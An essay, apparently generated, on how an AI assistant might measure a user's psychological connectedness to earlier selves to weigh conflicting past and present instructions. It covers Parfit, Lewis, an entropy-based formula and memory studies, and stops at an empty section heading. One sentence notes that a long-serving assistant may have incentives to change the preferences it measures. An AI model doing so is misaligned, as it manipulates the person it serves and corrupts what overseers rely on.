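# Estimating psychological connectedness: what an AI could measure, and how far the measurement could be trusted

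## What psychological connectedness is, and why an AI might need to estimate it

Psychological connectedness consists of direct psychological links between a person at one time and the same person at another. A woman of sixty-one may still remember experiences she had at forty-one, have carried out plans she made then, and have kept many of her beliefs, desires, values and traits. The more of these links she has, the more connected she is to her earlier self. The philosopher Derek Parfit defined the term in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) as part of an argument about what makes someone the same person over time. Philosophers have since applied the idea to rational choice, and some researchers now discuss related questions about AI systems that would serve one person for many years.

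Suppose an AI assistant has twenty years of this woman's messages, diaries, bank records and instructions. At forty-one she told it to give a tenth of her income to famine relief every year, explained why at length, and said it should continue even if she later lost interest. At sixty-one she tells it to stop, because she would rather help her grandchildren. Both instructions are clear, and she was of sound mind when she gave each one. The assistant could give the earlier instruction more or less weight depending on how connected she still is to the woman who gave it. To do that, it would need an estimate of her connectedness that it could use in a calculation.

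### Connectedness and continuity

Parfit began with John Locke's suggestion that being the same person as someone in the past means remembering having their experiences. Taken literally, this fails because people forget things they did. Parfit, for example, could not remember putting on his shirt that morning. He therefore allowed chains of memories to link distant times, and added links other than memory.

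In Parfit's account, a direct connection can hold between an experience and the later memory of it, or between an intention and the later act that carries it out. It also holds when someone continues to have a belief, a desire or any other psychological feature. An earlier statement, Parfit (1973), describes this last kind slightly differently, as a relation between different expressions of one lasting character trait. The earlier wording is closer to what an assistant would find in its records, since a diary or a bank statement contains expressions of generosity but not the trait itself.

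Two person-stages are psychologically connected when direct psychological connections hold between them. A person-stage is a person as they are during a short period, such as a day or a year. Connectedness comes in degrees. There might be several thousand direct connections between a person today and that person yesterday, or only one. Parfit calls connectedness strong when there are enough direct connections, and he suggested that enough is at least half the number that usually hold over a day in the lives of nearly all actual people. Two person-stages are psychologically continuous when overlapping chains of strong connectedness link them.

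Continuity is transitive, but strong connectedness is not. A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between X and Y and between Y and Z, it also holds between X and Z. Identity is also transitive. If Bertie was the philosopher Russell, and Russell was the author of *Why I Am Not a Christian*, then Bertie was its author. By contrast, the woman today is strongly connected to herself yesterday, who was strongly connected to herself the day before, and so on back for twenty years, but few of the connections that last from one day to the next last all twenty years. Parfit concluded that identity over time cannot consist in strong connectedness, though continuity can be part of it.

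The assistant should estimate connectedness, because it varies enough to distinguish a woman who has kept all her convictions since she was forty-one from one who has abandoned them. Continuity would be the same for both women, since it holds without a break through nearly every ordinary adult life.

Parfit also argued that connectedness matters in its own right. If in two days your only memories were of tomorrow, the chain of daily memories would be intact, but most people would still regard losing the rest as terrible. He made the same point about love and long-held aims, which a person can lose one by one without breaking continuity.

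Some psychological connections tell us very little because they involve features that almost everyone shares. If an estimate counted the ability to speak, for example, almost any two adults would count as connected. Parfit imagined beings who reproduce by splitting in two, and compared the first of them, Eve, with a descendant fifty places down the line. The descendant can still speak and swim, and has inherited knowledge of many general facts, but has none of the features that set Eve apart from everyone else in the community. The two therefore lack distinctive connections, which are connections in features that differ between people.

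### The causal requirement

Two stages can match without being connected. In Parfit's example, a climber is knocked unconscious in a fall just after his companion shouts something. The companion later tells him what the shout was, and years afterwards the climber seems to remember hearing it. The apparent memory is accurate, because he did hear the shout. But people do not retain their last few experiences before such a blow, and the apparent memory comes from the companion's report. In the ordinary sense, a person remembers an experience only if they seem to remember it, they had it, and the apparent memory causally depends on the experience in the normal way.

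Bishop Butler objected that Locke's use of memory to explain identity was circular, because we can remember only our own experiences, so memory presupposes identity. Parfit replied with Sydney Shoemaker's concept of quasi-memory. A quasi-memory needs an apparent memory, an experience that someone had, and the right kind of causal link between them. The experience need not belong to the person who seems to remember it. In Parfit's example, surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain. Jane has never been to Italy, but she now seems to remember lightning striking a bell-tower in Venice, which Paul saw. She has an accurate quasi-memory of Paul's experience, though it gives her knowledge only because she knows roughly how it got there.

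What counts as the right kind of cause is open to dispute, and Parfit distinguished three versions of the psychological account of identity:

| Version | Cause required | Would a copied memory trace count? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | The normal cause | No |
| Wide | Any reliable cause | Yes, if the copying is reliable |
| Widest | Any cause | Yes |

Parfit preferred the two broader versions. He compared an unusual but reliable cause to an artificial eye, which gives us something just as good as seeing, even if we don't call it seeing.

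In *Reasons and Persons*, the narrow, wide and widest versions give different answers mainly in science fiction cases. With a long-serving assistant, they would differ in everyday life. Suppose the assistant shows the woman her own diary entry about a visit to a refugee camp, and after several readings she seems to remember the visit. If the entry revived a trace that had survived in her brain, there is a connection on every version. If the entry supplied the whole scene, there is a connection on the widest version but not on the narrow one, and on the wide version we have to decide whether an accurate log is a reliable cause of the relevant kind. She could describe the visit in exactly the same words in either case.

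Intentions raise the same difficulty. She may have written at forty-one that she meant to learn Arabic, forgotten the plan, and learned the language at fifty-five only because an employer sent her on a course. The records would match, but she would not have carried out her earlier intention. An estimate of connectedness therefore needs data about causes as well as resemblance.

### Whether concern should follow connectedness

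Parfit cared about the degree of connectedness because he thought it affects whether a person can rationally care less about parts of their own future. Suppose someone will have a day of pain tomorrow and another in forty years. Connectedness and continuity are the two relations that give a person reason for special concern about their own future, and connectedness will be much weaker in forty years. So, he argued, it cannot be irrational to care less about the later pain. This discount, which is permitted but not required, is for weakened connections rather than for time itself, and it would make little difference over the next few months.

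Parfit also did not think that the value of one's relation to a later self depends only on the number of psychological connections. If hypnosis rid someone of laziness, a fear of flying and a nicotine addiction, connectedness would drop, but the person might welcome every change. An assistant that discounted the later self for each lost connection would wrongly treat this successful cure as a loss.

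*Eigenism* (2026), which proposes an ethical theory built on a numerical connectedness function, cites Jeff McMahan and Nils Holtug as suggesting that rational concern within a life should scale with psychological relatedness. Many other philosophers reject this claim. Henry Sidgwick regarded equal concern for all parts of one's conscious life as perhaps the most prominent element in the common notion of rationality. A defender of equal concern can add that every part of a person's future is equally *theirs*. Parfit thought this was true but too trivial to justify equal concern. He pointed out that a man's distant cousins are as much his relatives as his children are, but that this does not entitle them to the same inheritance.

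Richard Swinburne and John Perry had opposed views of what persons are, but both held that if identity consists only of such continuities, they give us no special reason to care about our own future. Parfit admitted that he could not refute this. Adams (1989) more broadly disputed the practical implications Parfit drew from his account of identity.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes a more technical objection about how connections decay, which he credits to Arif Ahmed. Passing thoughts and impressions vanish within an hour, while character traits and important memories last for decades. A person's connectedness to her present self therefore falls steeply between a minute and an hour from now, but hardly at all between the same two moments a year later. If her concern for her future followed that curve, she would discount a delay heavily when it was near and an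 equal delay lightly when it was far off. Her preferences could then reverse as the date approached, and a sequence of choices could leave her with less than if she had kept her first option. Ahmed takes this exposure to loss as a sign of irrationality, but Pettigrew denies that it is one.

People seem to behave somewhat as Parfit described, whether or not they should. In experiments reported by Bartels, participants who rated two parts of their life as more connected discounted money and other benefits less over the interval between them. These ratings measured how connected participants felt, not how many psychological links there actually were.

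Parfit's argument concerns the future, but the woman's conflict is with a wish from the past, so her case needs one more step. Richard Brandt thought it strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew disagrees. He imagines Blandine, who prepared for years to be a musician and has just come to prefer physics. He argues that she may reasonably give some weight to her old values, because she now benefits from sacrifices her earlier selves made. This argument appeals to something like gratitude, and it would support giving the earlier wish some weight even if few connections remained. Connectedness is therefore at most one of the grounds an assistant could use to set the weights.

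### Where an AI would need the number

Designers of AI systems commonly treat a person's preferences as fixed and try to satisfy them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains why this fails over long periods. If a preference changes because the person has learned something, an assistant can aim at what they would want if better informed. But some changes come from drift, a deliberate decision or a transformative experience, and in those cases the later preference is no better informed than the earlier one. One response is to add up the preferences of a person's successive stages, but this requires deciding how much weight to give past, present and future stages.

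Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not recommend this method. They object that it overlooks the practical unity that makes someone a person rather than just a collection of moments. They would rather train assistants to meet agreed standards of good assistance. Such an assistant would not manipulate people, and would leave room for their values to change through reflection, choice or even drift. The objection is serious, but such an assistant would still have to respond somehow to the two instructions about famine relief.

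An estimate of connectedness would enter Pettigrew's decision rule through the weights given to a person's different selves. For each option and each way the world might turn out, the rule multiplies the utility that each self assigns to that outcome by that self's weight, then adds the products. It averages these sums over the outcomes, using their probabilities given the option, and recommends the option with the highest average.

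Suppose that, on a common scale, the woman at forty-one assigns 10 to continuing the donations and 0 to stopping, while at sixty-one she assigns 0 to continuing and 6 to stopping. Suppose also that the outcomes are certain, and that an assistant gives the earlier stage a weight of *w* and the present one 1 − *w*. Continuing then scores higher than stopping if 10*w* is greater than 6(1 − *w*), or *w* is above 0.375. An assistant that set *w* at 0.40 would continue the donations, and one that set it at 0.35 would stop them. These figures are invented, and the example assumes that we can compare utilities between stages, which is contested. But it shows how a small error in an estimate could decide what happens to someone's money.

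Designers who avoid setting explicit weights can still set them unintentionally. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that a system that learns only from historical preferences gives all the weight to the user's past selves and none to future ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) considers an assistant that serves only a person's initial preferences, and likens this objective to a theory of rationality, discussed by Parfit, on which people should follow their present aims. Such an assistant gives no independent weight to what the person later comes to want. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls the choice between keeping a user's original values and following their current ones the Anchoring Problem. He argues that a personalised adviser should work through apparent changes of value in dialogue with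 the user. An estimate of connectedness might inform that dialogue, but it would not establish which of the user's selves the assistant ought to obey.

### Three tests for an estimate

A figure for connectedness is useful here only if two analysts who knew everything about both stages of the woman's life would arrive at the same number, or could at least identify the assumption they disagree about. Parfit's definitions do not guarantee this. He speaks of thousands of connections but gives no rule for counting them, so a religious faith could count as one connection or several hundred. The count also depends on whether we use the narrow or the widest version, and on whether we exclude connections that nearly everyone shares.

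The figure also has to stay consistent when the assistant changes its elicitation, the procedure by which it draws out a person's memories, preferences or values. If the woman appears close to her earlier self when she rates a list of values but remote from it when she talks about her life, the result depends on how the assistant asks and may reveal little about her. A related difficulty arises when the assistant questions her repeatedly. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), on AI systems that learn from people's moral judgments, distinguishes changes that reflect well-formed preferences from those that arise because a person has not yet formed stable ones. In the woman's case, the second kind could look like a loss of connectedness even though she had no stable preferences to lose.

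Finally, the figure has to be hard for the principal, the person the AI acts for, to manipulate. Once the woman knows that a low figure would release her from the famine-relief instruction, she has a reason to play down what she remembers and to describe her old convictions as those of a stranger. She needs no technical skill to do this, only a guess about which answers count. Lang warns that an adviser relying only on testimony is vulnerable to both deception and poor self-insight, and he favours combining testimony with behavioural data. The assistant needs watching too, since a system that serves someone for decades may have incentives to change the preferences it is measuring.

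## Formulas that turn connections into a number

A formula for connectedness must specify four things. The unit is what counts as one connection, such as a single remembered visit or a single conviction. The weights determine how much each connection, or kind of connection, adds to the total. The normalisation sets the total that corresponds to a score of 1, because a count of 4,000 connections means little unless we know how many were possible. The time span covers both the gap between the two person-stages and the length of each stage. Philosophers have usually left at least one of these open, since an argument about identity rarely needs a figure, but an assistant that uses connectedness to decide what to do about the famine-relief instruction has to specify all four.

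### Parfit's threshold

Parfit came nearest to a formula when he defined strong connectedness as having at least half the connections that nearly everyone keeps from one day to the next. This definition fixes the time span at a day and measures a person's connections as a fraction of the normal number. If that number were 4,000, a person would be strongly connected to herself yesterday as long as she had kept at least 2,000.

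The definition doesn't specify units or weights. In an endnote, Parfit admitted that there are many ways to count direct connections, and he suggested giving more weight to distinctive ones. His example of an undistinctive connection was the memory of how to speak English. In a later endnote, he excluded things like remembering how to walk from the psychological criterion of identity altogether.

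The score depends a good deal on whether connections that nearly everyone shares get less weight or none. Suppose an earlier stage had 100 features, 60 common to nearly everyone and 40 distinctive, and a later stage has kept all 60 common features but only 10 of the distinctive ones. If every feature counts equally, the score is 70/100, or 0.70. If a common feature counts half as much as a distinctive one, the score is 40/70, or about 0.57. If common features don't count at all, the score is 10/40, or 0.25.

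Connections between parts of a life vary in strength as well as in number, as Parfit wrote in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, a reply to the philosopher David Lewis. *Reasons and Persons* describes an imaginary case in which two people fuse into one. When their desires conflict, the stronger desire survives in a weakened form. A desire can also weaken without fusion, as when a woman who was once passionate about famine relief comes to regard it as one worthy cause among others. A plain count has to record her conviction as either kept or lost. A formula that allows fractions can record it as half kept, but someone would have to define what counts as half a conviction.

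It is not obvious what should count as one memory connection. Gustafsson's *Is Psychology What Matters in Survival?* discusses an old example about a general. As a young officer he captured a flag, and at the time he remembered being flogged as a boy. In old age he still remembers the flogging, but nothing about the flag or anything since. If the only connections are those between an experience and a later memory of it, the general is connected to the boy but not to the officer, even though the officer is more recent. An assistant using this count therefore could not infer connectedness from the number of years alone. Parfit also counted any psychological feature that a person continues to have, and on this broader count the general and the officer are connected because both remember the flogging.

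Gustafsson cites Anthony Brueckner's objection that it is hard to see why a threshold of half should be special. Gustafsson adds that a threshold may suit an analysis of identity, which is all or nothing, but makes less sense in an analysis of what matters in survival, which should allow for degrees. An assistant needs the second kind of analysis, because it needs to know how connected the woman is to her earlier self, and a threshold would discard most of that information.

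Parfit's normalisation doesn't work for long intervals either. Much of what a person keeps from yesterday is memory of small events, and nearly all of that will be gone in twenty years. Almost everyone would therefore score close to zero over two decades if measured against a normal day. One alternative is to divide by the number of features the earlier stage had, and another is to divide by what people typically keep over the same interval. If the woman has kept 36 per cent of her features since she was forty-one and most people keep 30 per cent, her score is 0.36 by the first method and 1.2 by the second. Both scores are correct, but the second would make her look as if she had hardly changed.

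### Lewis's Methuselah

Lewis's "Survival and Identity" (1976) describes Methuselah, who lives for 969 years and gradually loses his connectedness to his earlier self as new memories, opinions and ambitions replace his old ones. To make the example definite, Lewis supposed that two of Methuselah's stages are related closely enough to belong to one person only if they are no more than 137 years apart. On Lewis's theory, a person is a collection of stages, all related in this way to one another, that is not part of any larger such collection.

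Every 137-year stretch of Methuselah's life meets this condition. On his 300th birthday, one stretch that began when he was 163 is ending, another that will last until he is 437 is beginning, and infinitely many others are under way. His body therefore contains infinitely many persons at once, and the persons at the end of his life are different from those at the beginning. *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?* (2001) explains that Lewis accepted both results because he held that identity itself requires connectedness. The standard psychological view requires only continuity.

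The 137-year limit is arbitrary, but it affects who counts as the same person. Methuselah at 300 and Methuselah at 420 are stages of the same person if the limit is 137 years, but not if it is 100, though his memories and character are the same in either case. Lewis responded by letting personhood come in degrees. Identity cannot hold to a degree, but a collection of stages can be more or less of a person, depending on how closely its members are related. An assistant can follow this advice by keeping the degree and never converting it into a verdict on whether the woman is still the person who gave the instruction.

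Parfit thought Lewis chose Methuselah because he was worried only about cases in which the relation becomes so weak that survival is in doubt. Ordinary lives seldom go that far, but connectedness still varies within them, and is weaker between now and old age than between now and next year. An assistant is concerned with this ordinary variation, so a formula that could distinguish Methuselah at 100 from Methuselah at 900 but gave every eighty-year human life the same score would not help it.

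The score also depends on how long a stage lasts. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, leaves open how long a person-stage can last before it becomes a segment of a person, because his argument doesn't depend on the answer. A single day in the woman's life at forty-one contains hundreds of passing thoughts and moods that will be gone by the weekend. If the assistant instead takes a whole year and counts only what lasted through it, it has already filtered out most of what was going to disappear, so the year-long stage will score much higher over the same two decades.

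A very short stage can produce odder results. Gustafsson quotes Parfit's example of a sleeping pill that erases memories of the half-hour before sleep. A stage from that half-hour has no memory connections to the next morning, although one from earlier that evening has many. An assistant that sampled one moment of the woman's life could likewise pick one with unusually few connections.

### Measuring connections in bits

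*Eigenism*, by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, avoids counting connections by measuring information. Its main use for connectedness is to decide how much an agent should care about the wellbeing of other beings, including copies of itself, and not how much weight an old instruction deserves. But it contains an explicit formula:

$$c_u(i) = \frac{\phi_i(u)}{H(u)}$$

Here *u* is a pattern, meaning the memories, values and other features that make up someone's identity, and *i* is any being that may carry part of it. The numerator is the Shapley share of the pattern that *i* carries, and the denominator is the pattern's entropy. In the woman's case, *u* would be her pattern at forty-one and *i* the woman at sixty-one.

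Entropy measures how uncertain we are about something before we look. If a feature can take several values with probabilities *p*, its entropy in bits is

$$H(X) = -\sum p \log_2 p$$

If the woman is equally likely to care most about any of eight causes, the entropy is 3 bits, because three well-chosen yes-or-no questions would identify the cause. If 99 people in 100 share a feature, the entropy is only about 0.08 bits, so features that nearly everyone has get little weight, much as Parfit wanted.

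A drawback of weighting by entropy is that a rare conviction would get no more weight than a nearly universal one, unless another part of the formula made up the difference. If only one person in 100 holds a conviction, the entropy of the question "does she hold it?" is about 0.08 bits, the same as if 99 in 100 held it. Learning that she does hold the rare conviction would give about 6.6 bits of information, but entropy is an average over both answers, and the other answer is far more likely.

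The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951, divides credit among people who contribute to a joint result. We imagine the contributors arriving one at a time, credit each with what they add to what is already there, and average that credit over every possible order of arrival. If two people carry the same 3-bit memory, whoever arrives first adds 3 bits and the other adds nothing, so each gets 1.5 bits on average. With three carriers, each would get 1 bit.

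A full calculation for a whole population would be very expensive. *Eigenism* therefore offers a simpler version, which treats the pattern as a set of independent pieces, or "tiles":

$$c_u(i) = \frac{H(X_1)/n(X_1) + H(X_2)/n(X_2) + \cdots}{H(u)}$$

The numbered *X*s are the tiles that *i* shares with the pattern. We divide each tile's entropy by *n(X)*, the number of existing beings who carry that tile. We then add up the results and divide the sum by the entropy of the whole pattern.

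Suppose the woman's pattern at forty-one had just three tiles: a memory of visiting a refugee camp (5 bits), a conviction about famine relief (3 bits) and a plan to learn Arabic (2 bits). At sixty-one she still has the memory and the conviction but has dropped the plan. One friend shares the conviction, and nobody else carries any of the tiles. Her score is

$$\frac{5 + 3/2}{10} = 0.65$$

If she now tells the friend about the refugee camp, and the friend's knowledge counts as the same tile, her score falls to (2.5 + 1.5)/10, or 0.40, even though she hasn't forgotten anything or changed her mind. The friend now has the same two tiles and also scores 0.40, so by this formula the friend is as connected to the woman's earlier self as the woman is.

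The assumption that the tiles are independent can also fail. If everyone who believes in famine relief also believes in foreign aid, and nobody else does, the two convictions together contain no more information than either does alone. Adding their entropies would count the same information twice. Convictions often cluster like this, so the assistant would need to know how they go together in the population before using the simpler formula.

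### Second-hand knowledge and copies

Whether the friend carries the camp memory depends on what counts as a tile. By the standard Parfit applied to the injured climber, the friend has only a report of the camp, not a memory of it, so the woman's score would stay at 0.65.

A measure of shared information gives a different result, because it depends on how much one thing reveals about another, not on how the knowledge arrived. The friend's report reveals something about the woman's pattern, so it should add to her score. We could split the tile into facts that a report can convey, worth perhaps 2 bits, and details only a witness would have, worth the other 3. Her score would then be (3 + 1 + 1.5)/10, or 0.55. *Eigenism* leaves open whether a connectedness function should cover all information or only psychological contents. An assistant would have to choose, because almost everything a person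 tells anyone is second-hand knowledge of this kind.

The assistant's own records raise a similar problem. If it has stored her account of the camp and her reasons for giving, it may count as another carrier of both tiles. In the original case, those records alone would lower her score from 0.65 to (2.5 + 1)/10, or 0.35. In Hendrycks's framework, only beings with wellbeing count as carriers, so whether her score falls depends on whether the assistant is sentient. It would be very odd to have to settle that question to measure how much she has changed since she was forty-one.

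These results come from a rule designed mainly for minds that can be copied. Suppose an AI runs as a thousand identical instances, and an engineer shuts down 999 of them. The formula gives each instance a share of 0.001 before the shutdown and gives the remaining one a share of 1 afterward. The whole pattern survives, so *Eigenism* compares the shutdown to closing redundant browser tabs. Dividing credit among carriers makes sense if the aim is to locate a pattern and measure how much would be lost if one carrier disappeared.

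An assistant comparing two stages of a woman's life instead needs to measure what she has kept, and it mostly doesn't matter how many other people have the same thing. If a million people share her conviction about famine relief, which is the value behind the disputed instruction, its contribution to her score shrinks from 3 bits to three millionths of a bit. Parfit's idea of a distinctive connection is more useful here, because a conviction that half the population holds still differs between people.

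One fix would be to keep the entropies but not divide by *n(X)*. The woman would then score (5 + 3)/10, or 0.80, whatever she told her friends. But rare convictions would again get too little weight, so the assistant would also need another way to adjust for how unusual a feature is. It would have to keep that adjustment fixed so that her score did not change when other people changed their minds.

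Sharing a pattern with other people also lowers the maximum score. *Eigenism* gives illustrative estimates for a typical person at a single time: the person carries 0.577 of their own pattern, a spouse 0.093, an only child 0.085 and a best friend 0.020. Such a person's maximum score is therefore well below 1, even if no time passes and nothing changes. A recluse would have a higher maximum than someone with a long marriage and many close friends. If both kept the same share of their memories and values for twenty years, the recluse would score as more connected. Hendrycks describes the hours of exposure and rates of decay behind the estimates as informed guesses. The estimates also compare a person with other people, not with an earlier stage of the same person.

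Hendrycks also expects connectedness to decline over time, and cites the data processing inequality. Under this theorem, if each stage of a process depends only on the stage before it, later stages cannot contain more information about the beginning than earlier ones did. A human life with good records does not meet this condition, because records can carry information from an early stage directly to a much later one. The woman may have forgotten the camp by fifty-five and recovered the story from her diary at sixty-one. Whether this restores a connection depends on the causal questions that Parfit raised, which the theorem does not cover.

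### Two later stages compared

Most of the difficulties so far concern what to count, but another arises even when everyone agrees about what a person has kept. Suppose the assistant has sampled 40 memories, 10 intentions, and 10 values and traits from the woman's psychology at forty-one. By sixty-one, she might have reached either of two stages. In stage A, she remembers her earlier life well but has given up most of what she cared about. In stage B, she has forgotten a great deal but kept most of her values and traits.

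| | Earlier stage | Kept by A | Kept by B | Component score, A | Component score, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memories | 40 | 30 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Intentions | 10 | 4 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Values and traits | 10 | 3 | 8 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| All items | 60 | 37 | 23 | | |

A component score is the share of one kind of connection that a later stage has kept. The assistant has to combine the three component scores into a single number, the connectedness index. The simplest method is to pool all the items and take the share kept. A has kept 37 of 60 items, for an index of 0.62, and B has kept 23 of 60, for an index of 0.38.

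If the assistant instead gives each kind of connection equal weight, it averages the component scores. A gets (0.75 + 0.40 + 0.30)/3, or 0.48, and B gets (0.25 + 0.50 + 0.80)/3, or 0.52. B is now slightly ahead. With weights of 0.2 for memories, 0.2 for intentions and 0.6 for values and traits, the figures are:

$$A = 0.2(0.75) + 0.2(0.40) + 0.6(0.30) = 0.41$$

$$B = 0.2(0.25) + 0.2(0.50) + 0.6(0.80) = 0.63$$

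The order has reversed, although the judgments about each memory, intention and value are the same. Pooling still produces a weighted average, with each list weighted by its size. Memories got two-thirds of the weight because they made up 40 of the 60 items, and there were 40 only because the assistant had divided them more finely. A week in the refugee camp might yield one memory or fifteen, depending on whether the assistant lists the week as a whole or each conversation separately.

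The more coarsely the assistant groups her memories, the more connected B appears compared with A, even when the proportions they have kept stay the same. If the assistant sorts the memories into 20 episodes, of which A has kept 15 and B has kept 5, then A scores 22/40, or 0.55, and B scores 18/40, or 0.45. With 12 episodes, A has kept 9 and B has kept 3, and both score 0.50. With 8 episodes, A has kept 6 and B has kept 2, so A scores 13/28, or 0.46, and B scores 15/28, or 0.54.

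Hendrycks's approach of measuring in bits would solve this problem with counting, because a 5-bit memory divided into independent parts of 3 and 2 bits still totals 5 bits. But it replaces one arbitrary weighting with another that is at least as bad. A random ten-digit telephone number contains about 33 bits, while a belief that a person either has or lacks contains at most one, so a formula based on entropy would give more weight to remembering an old telephone number than to keeping one's faith.

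Hendrycks recognises the related problem that random noise has high entropy but is not part of anyone's identity. He proposes using effective complexity, which ignores noise and counts only the regularities in a pattern. This might solve the problem of the telephone number. However, the measure builds on a theory that defines information by the length of the shortest computer program that produces something, and no general procedure can calculate that length. Effective complexity would also count trivial regularities, such as a habit of taking sugar in tea, because it does not measure how much a regularity matters to the person who has it.

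Equal weighting isn't neutral either, because the scores then depend on the number of kinds instead of the number of items. Suppose the assistant treats values and traits as two separate kinds, with five items in each, and gives all four kinds equal weight. Values and traits together now get half the weight instead of a third, so A's score drops to 0.44 and B's rises to 0.59. Someone who preferred A could get the opposite effect by separating memories of people from memories of places.

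The result is also fragile when all three kinds have equal weight, because B's lead of about 0.03 depends on a single intention. If B had carried out four of her ten earlier intentions instead of five, the two stages would be exactly level at 0.48, and an assistant could easily misjudge one intention in ten.

For any set of weights, A comes out ahead only if

$$w_{\text{memories}} > w_{\text{values}} + 0.2\,w_{\text{intentions}}$$

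where the middle term is the weight for values and traits. So the ranking depends almost entirely on whether memories matter more than values and traits. There is some evidence about which of these people regard as more important, but arithmetic alone cannot settle it. If the assistant reports the three component scores alongside the index, the woman can at least see which judgment the index depends on.

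The choice could decide what happens to her donations. Suppose the assistant gives her present stage a weight of 1, since it is fully connected to itself, and gives her stage at forty-one a weight equal to the index. With the earlier utilities, continuing the donations is worth 10 times the index and stopping them is worth 6, so the assistant continues them if the index is above 0.6. With pooled counting, it continues them if she has become A and stops them if she has become B. With weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, it does the opposite. With equal weights, it stops them in both cases.

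## Retained memories and persisting intentions as evidence

The comparison of stages A and B assumed that the assistant knew which memories and intentions the woman had kept. In practice it would have to find out. Retained memories and persisting intentions each connect an earlier event to a later one. The assistant needs a record of the earlier event, because that event is over. It can observe the later event, but not always its cause.

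### Accuracy, consistency and confidence

A memory is accurate if it matches what happened, and consistent if it matches the person's earlier accounts of the event. Confidence is how sure the person feels about the memory. A memory connection in Parfit's sense needs accuracy and the right kind of cause. Researchers can often check only consistency, because nobody recorded what happened at the time.

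The longest study of this kind to retest the same people concerns the attacks of 11 September 2001. In *A Ten-Year Follow-Up of a Study of Memory*, Hirst, Phelps and colleagues (2015) surveyed people across the United States six days after the attacks about how they had heard the news, and again after 11, 35 and 119 months. Of those surveyed, 202 people completed all four surveys. The researchers compared six features of each person's story, such as whether the news came by radio or television, and scored a later answer 1 if it matched the first survey and 0 if it didn't. The average was 0.63 after 11 months, 0.56 after 35 and 0.59 after 119. Most of the forgetting therefore happened in the first year, and the slight rise at the end was not statistically significant.

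The participants seem to have been largely unaware of this. Their average confidence stayed above 4 on a five-point scale throughout, and after ten years it had almost no correlation with consistency (0.07). All but one of the 202 still answered at least five of the six questions. An assistant that only asked people whether they remembered how they heard the news would score nearly everyone close to 1, while one that compared their accounts would score the average person at about 0.6.

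Confidence is a better guide to ordinary memories than to dramatic ones. In *Confidence, Not Consistency, Characterizes Flashbulb Memories* (Talarico and Rubin, 2003), 54 students were asked the day after the attacks to record how they had heard the news and to describe a recent everyday event. Over the following months, both memories became less consistent at about the same rate, but the students lost confidence only in the everyday one. This is a problem for the assistant because the woman is likely to cite dramatic memories as proof that she is still the same person. However, these studies concern how people heard about an event, and she saw the refugee camp herself, so the findings may not apply to that memory.

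The dates an assistant chooses to compare could also mislead it. When participants in the ten-year study changed their story in the first year, they were more likely to repeat the new version later than to return to the original. If the woman's account of the camp changed at forty-two and then stayed the same, her accounts at fifty-one and sixty-one would agree, but both would be wrong. The assistant should compare what she says now with the earliest record it has. It should be especially careful with questions about feelings, because people are often inconsistent about their emotional reactions. Leaving out the study's question about feelings raises the ten-year average from 0.59 to 0.65.

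The score also depends on how strict the comparison is. *Flashbulb Memories in the Communication of the Diagnosis of Visual Impairment* describes mothers who gave two accounts, ten years apart, of how they had learned of their child's condition. Of these mothers, 53.3 per cent gave literally the same account and 44.7 per cent kept the meaning but not the words. The average score is 0.53 if only literal matches count, 0.76 if a match in meaning alone counts as half, and 0.98 if it counts in full.

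### How much people keep over decades

Diaries are dated records written at the time, and a few psychologists have used them to test their own memories. Marigold Linton recorded at least two events a day for six years and collected 5,500 records. Wagenaar recorded what happened each day, who was involved, and where and when, then tested himself using different combinations of these details as cues. The description of what happened was by far the most effective cue. White recorded one event a day for a year and tested himself at intervals over the next forty years.

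*If My Memory Serves Me Well* (Storms, 2024) describes these studies and adds one by Storms himself, a Belgian psychologist who had kept a diary for decades without planning to use it for research. At sixty, he used a computer program to divide 24 years of the diary, none of which he had reread, into 2,691 entries and show them to him in random order without dates. Of the 2,542 entries that described events, he remembered 1,625 (63.9 per cent), counting an event as remembered only if he could recall something about it that the entry didn't mention.

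Most of the entries came from the last eleven years, so the result doesn't mean that he would remember 64 per cent of events after 24 years. He also wrote down only what seemed important enough at the time, so the figure probably overstates how much he remembered of his life as a whole. An assistant that logged everything the woman did would find that she remembered a much smaller share.

Storms found it hard to answer yes or no when asked whether he remembered something, so he also rated each memory from 1 to 7. His average rating was 3.31, or about 0.39 when the scale is converted to run from 0 to 1. His score on the yes-or-no measure was 0.64, even though he judged the same memories at the same time. If the assistant switched between methods, it could mistake the change of scale for a large change in the woman.

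He remembered entries about travel (average rating 4.25) and work (3.59) better than entries about his children (2.87) or his wife (2.70). How well he remembered an event had no clear relation to how intimate it was. The best predictor was how often he had talked or thought about the event since, which accounted for more than a quarter of the variation in his ratings. He estimated this during the memory test itself, so a vivid memory may have led him to assume that he had often talked about it. Still, a memory score could partly reflect which stories a person likes to tell.

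Diamond, Armson and Levine (2020), in *The Truth Is Out There*, tested people's memories of two events, a mask fitting that a hospital required of its employees and an audio-guided art tour. Between two days and two years later, 74 participants described as much as they could, and the researchers checked each detail against what they knew had happened. Between 93 and 95 per cent of the details were correct, regardless of the participant's age or the length of the delay. But participants recalled less as time passed, and even at best they recalled only about a quarter of the experience, according to the Association for Psychological Science.

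People were 95 per cent accurate in this study but only about 60 per cent consistent in the other. The events and the delays were different, but I suspect that the form of the questions also matters. People describing an art tour freely can leave out whatever they are unsure of, while people answering a survey question about how they heard the news may feel they should give an answer even if they have to reconstruct it. Almost everyone in the survey gave an answer.

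If the woman mentions a detail of the camp without prompting, an assistant should therefore treat it as probably right. If she leaves a detail out, she may still remember it, and a better cue might bring it back. In *Replicating autobiographical memory research using social media*, Talarico (2021) tested her own memory with six years of social media posts and phone photographs, and found that images prompted memories better than text. Diamond warns in *How accurate is our memory?* that the high accuracy applies to recall without misinformation, leading questions or other events that are easy to confuse with the one in question. Questioning can itself produce false memories, so an assistant that quizzed her every month would soon no longer meet those conditions.

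### What a retention curve implies

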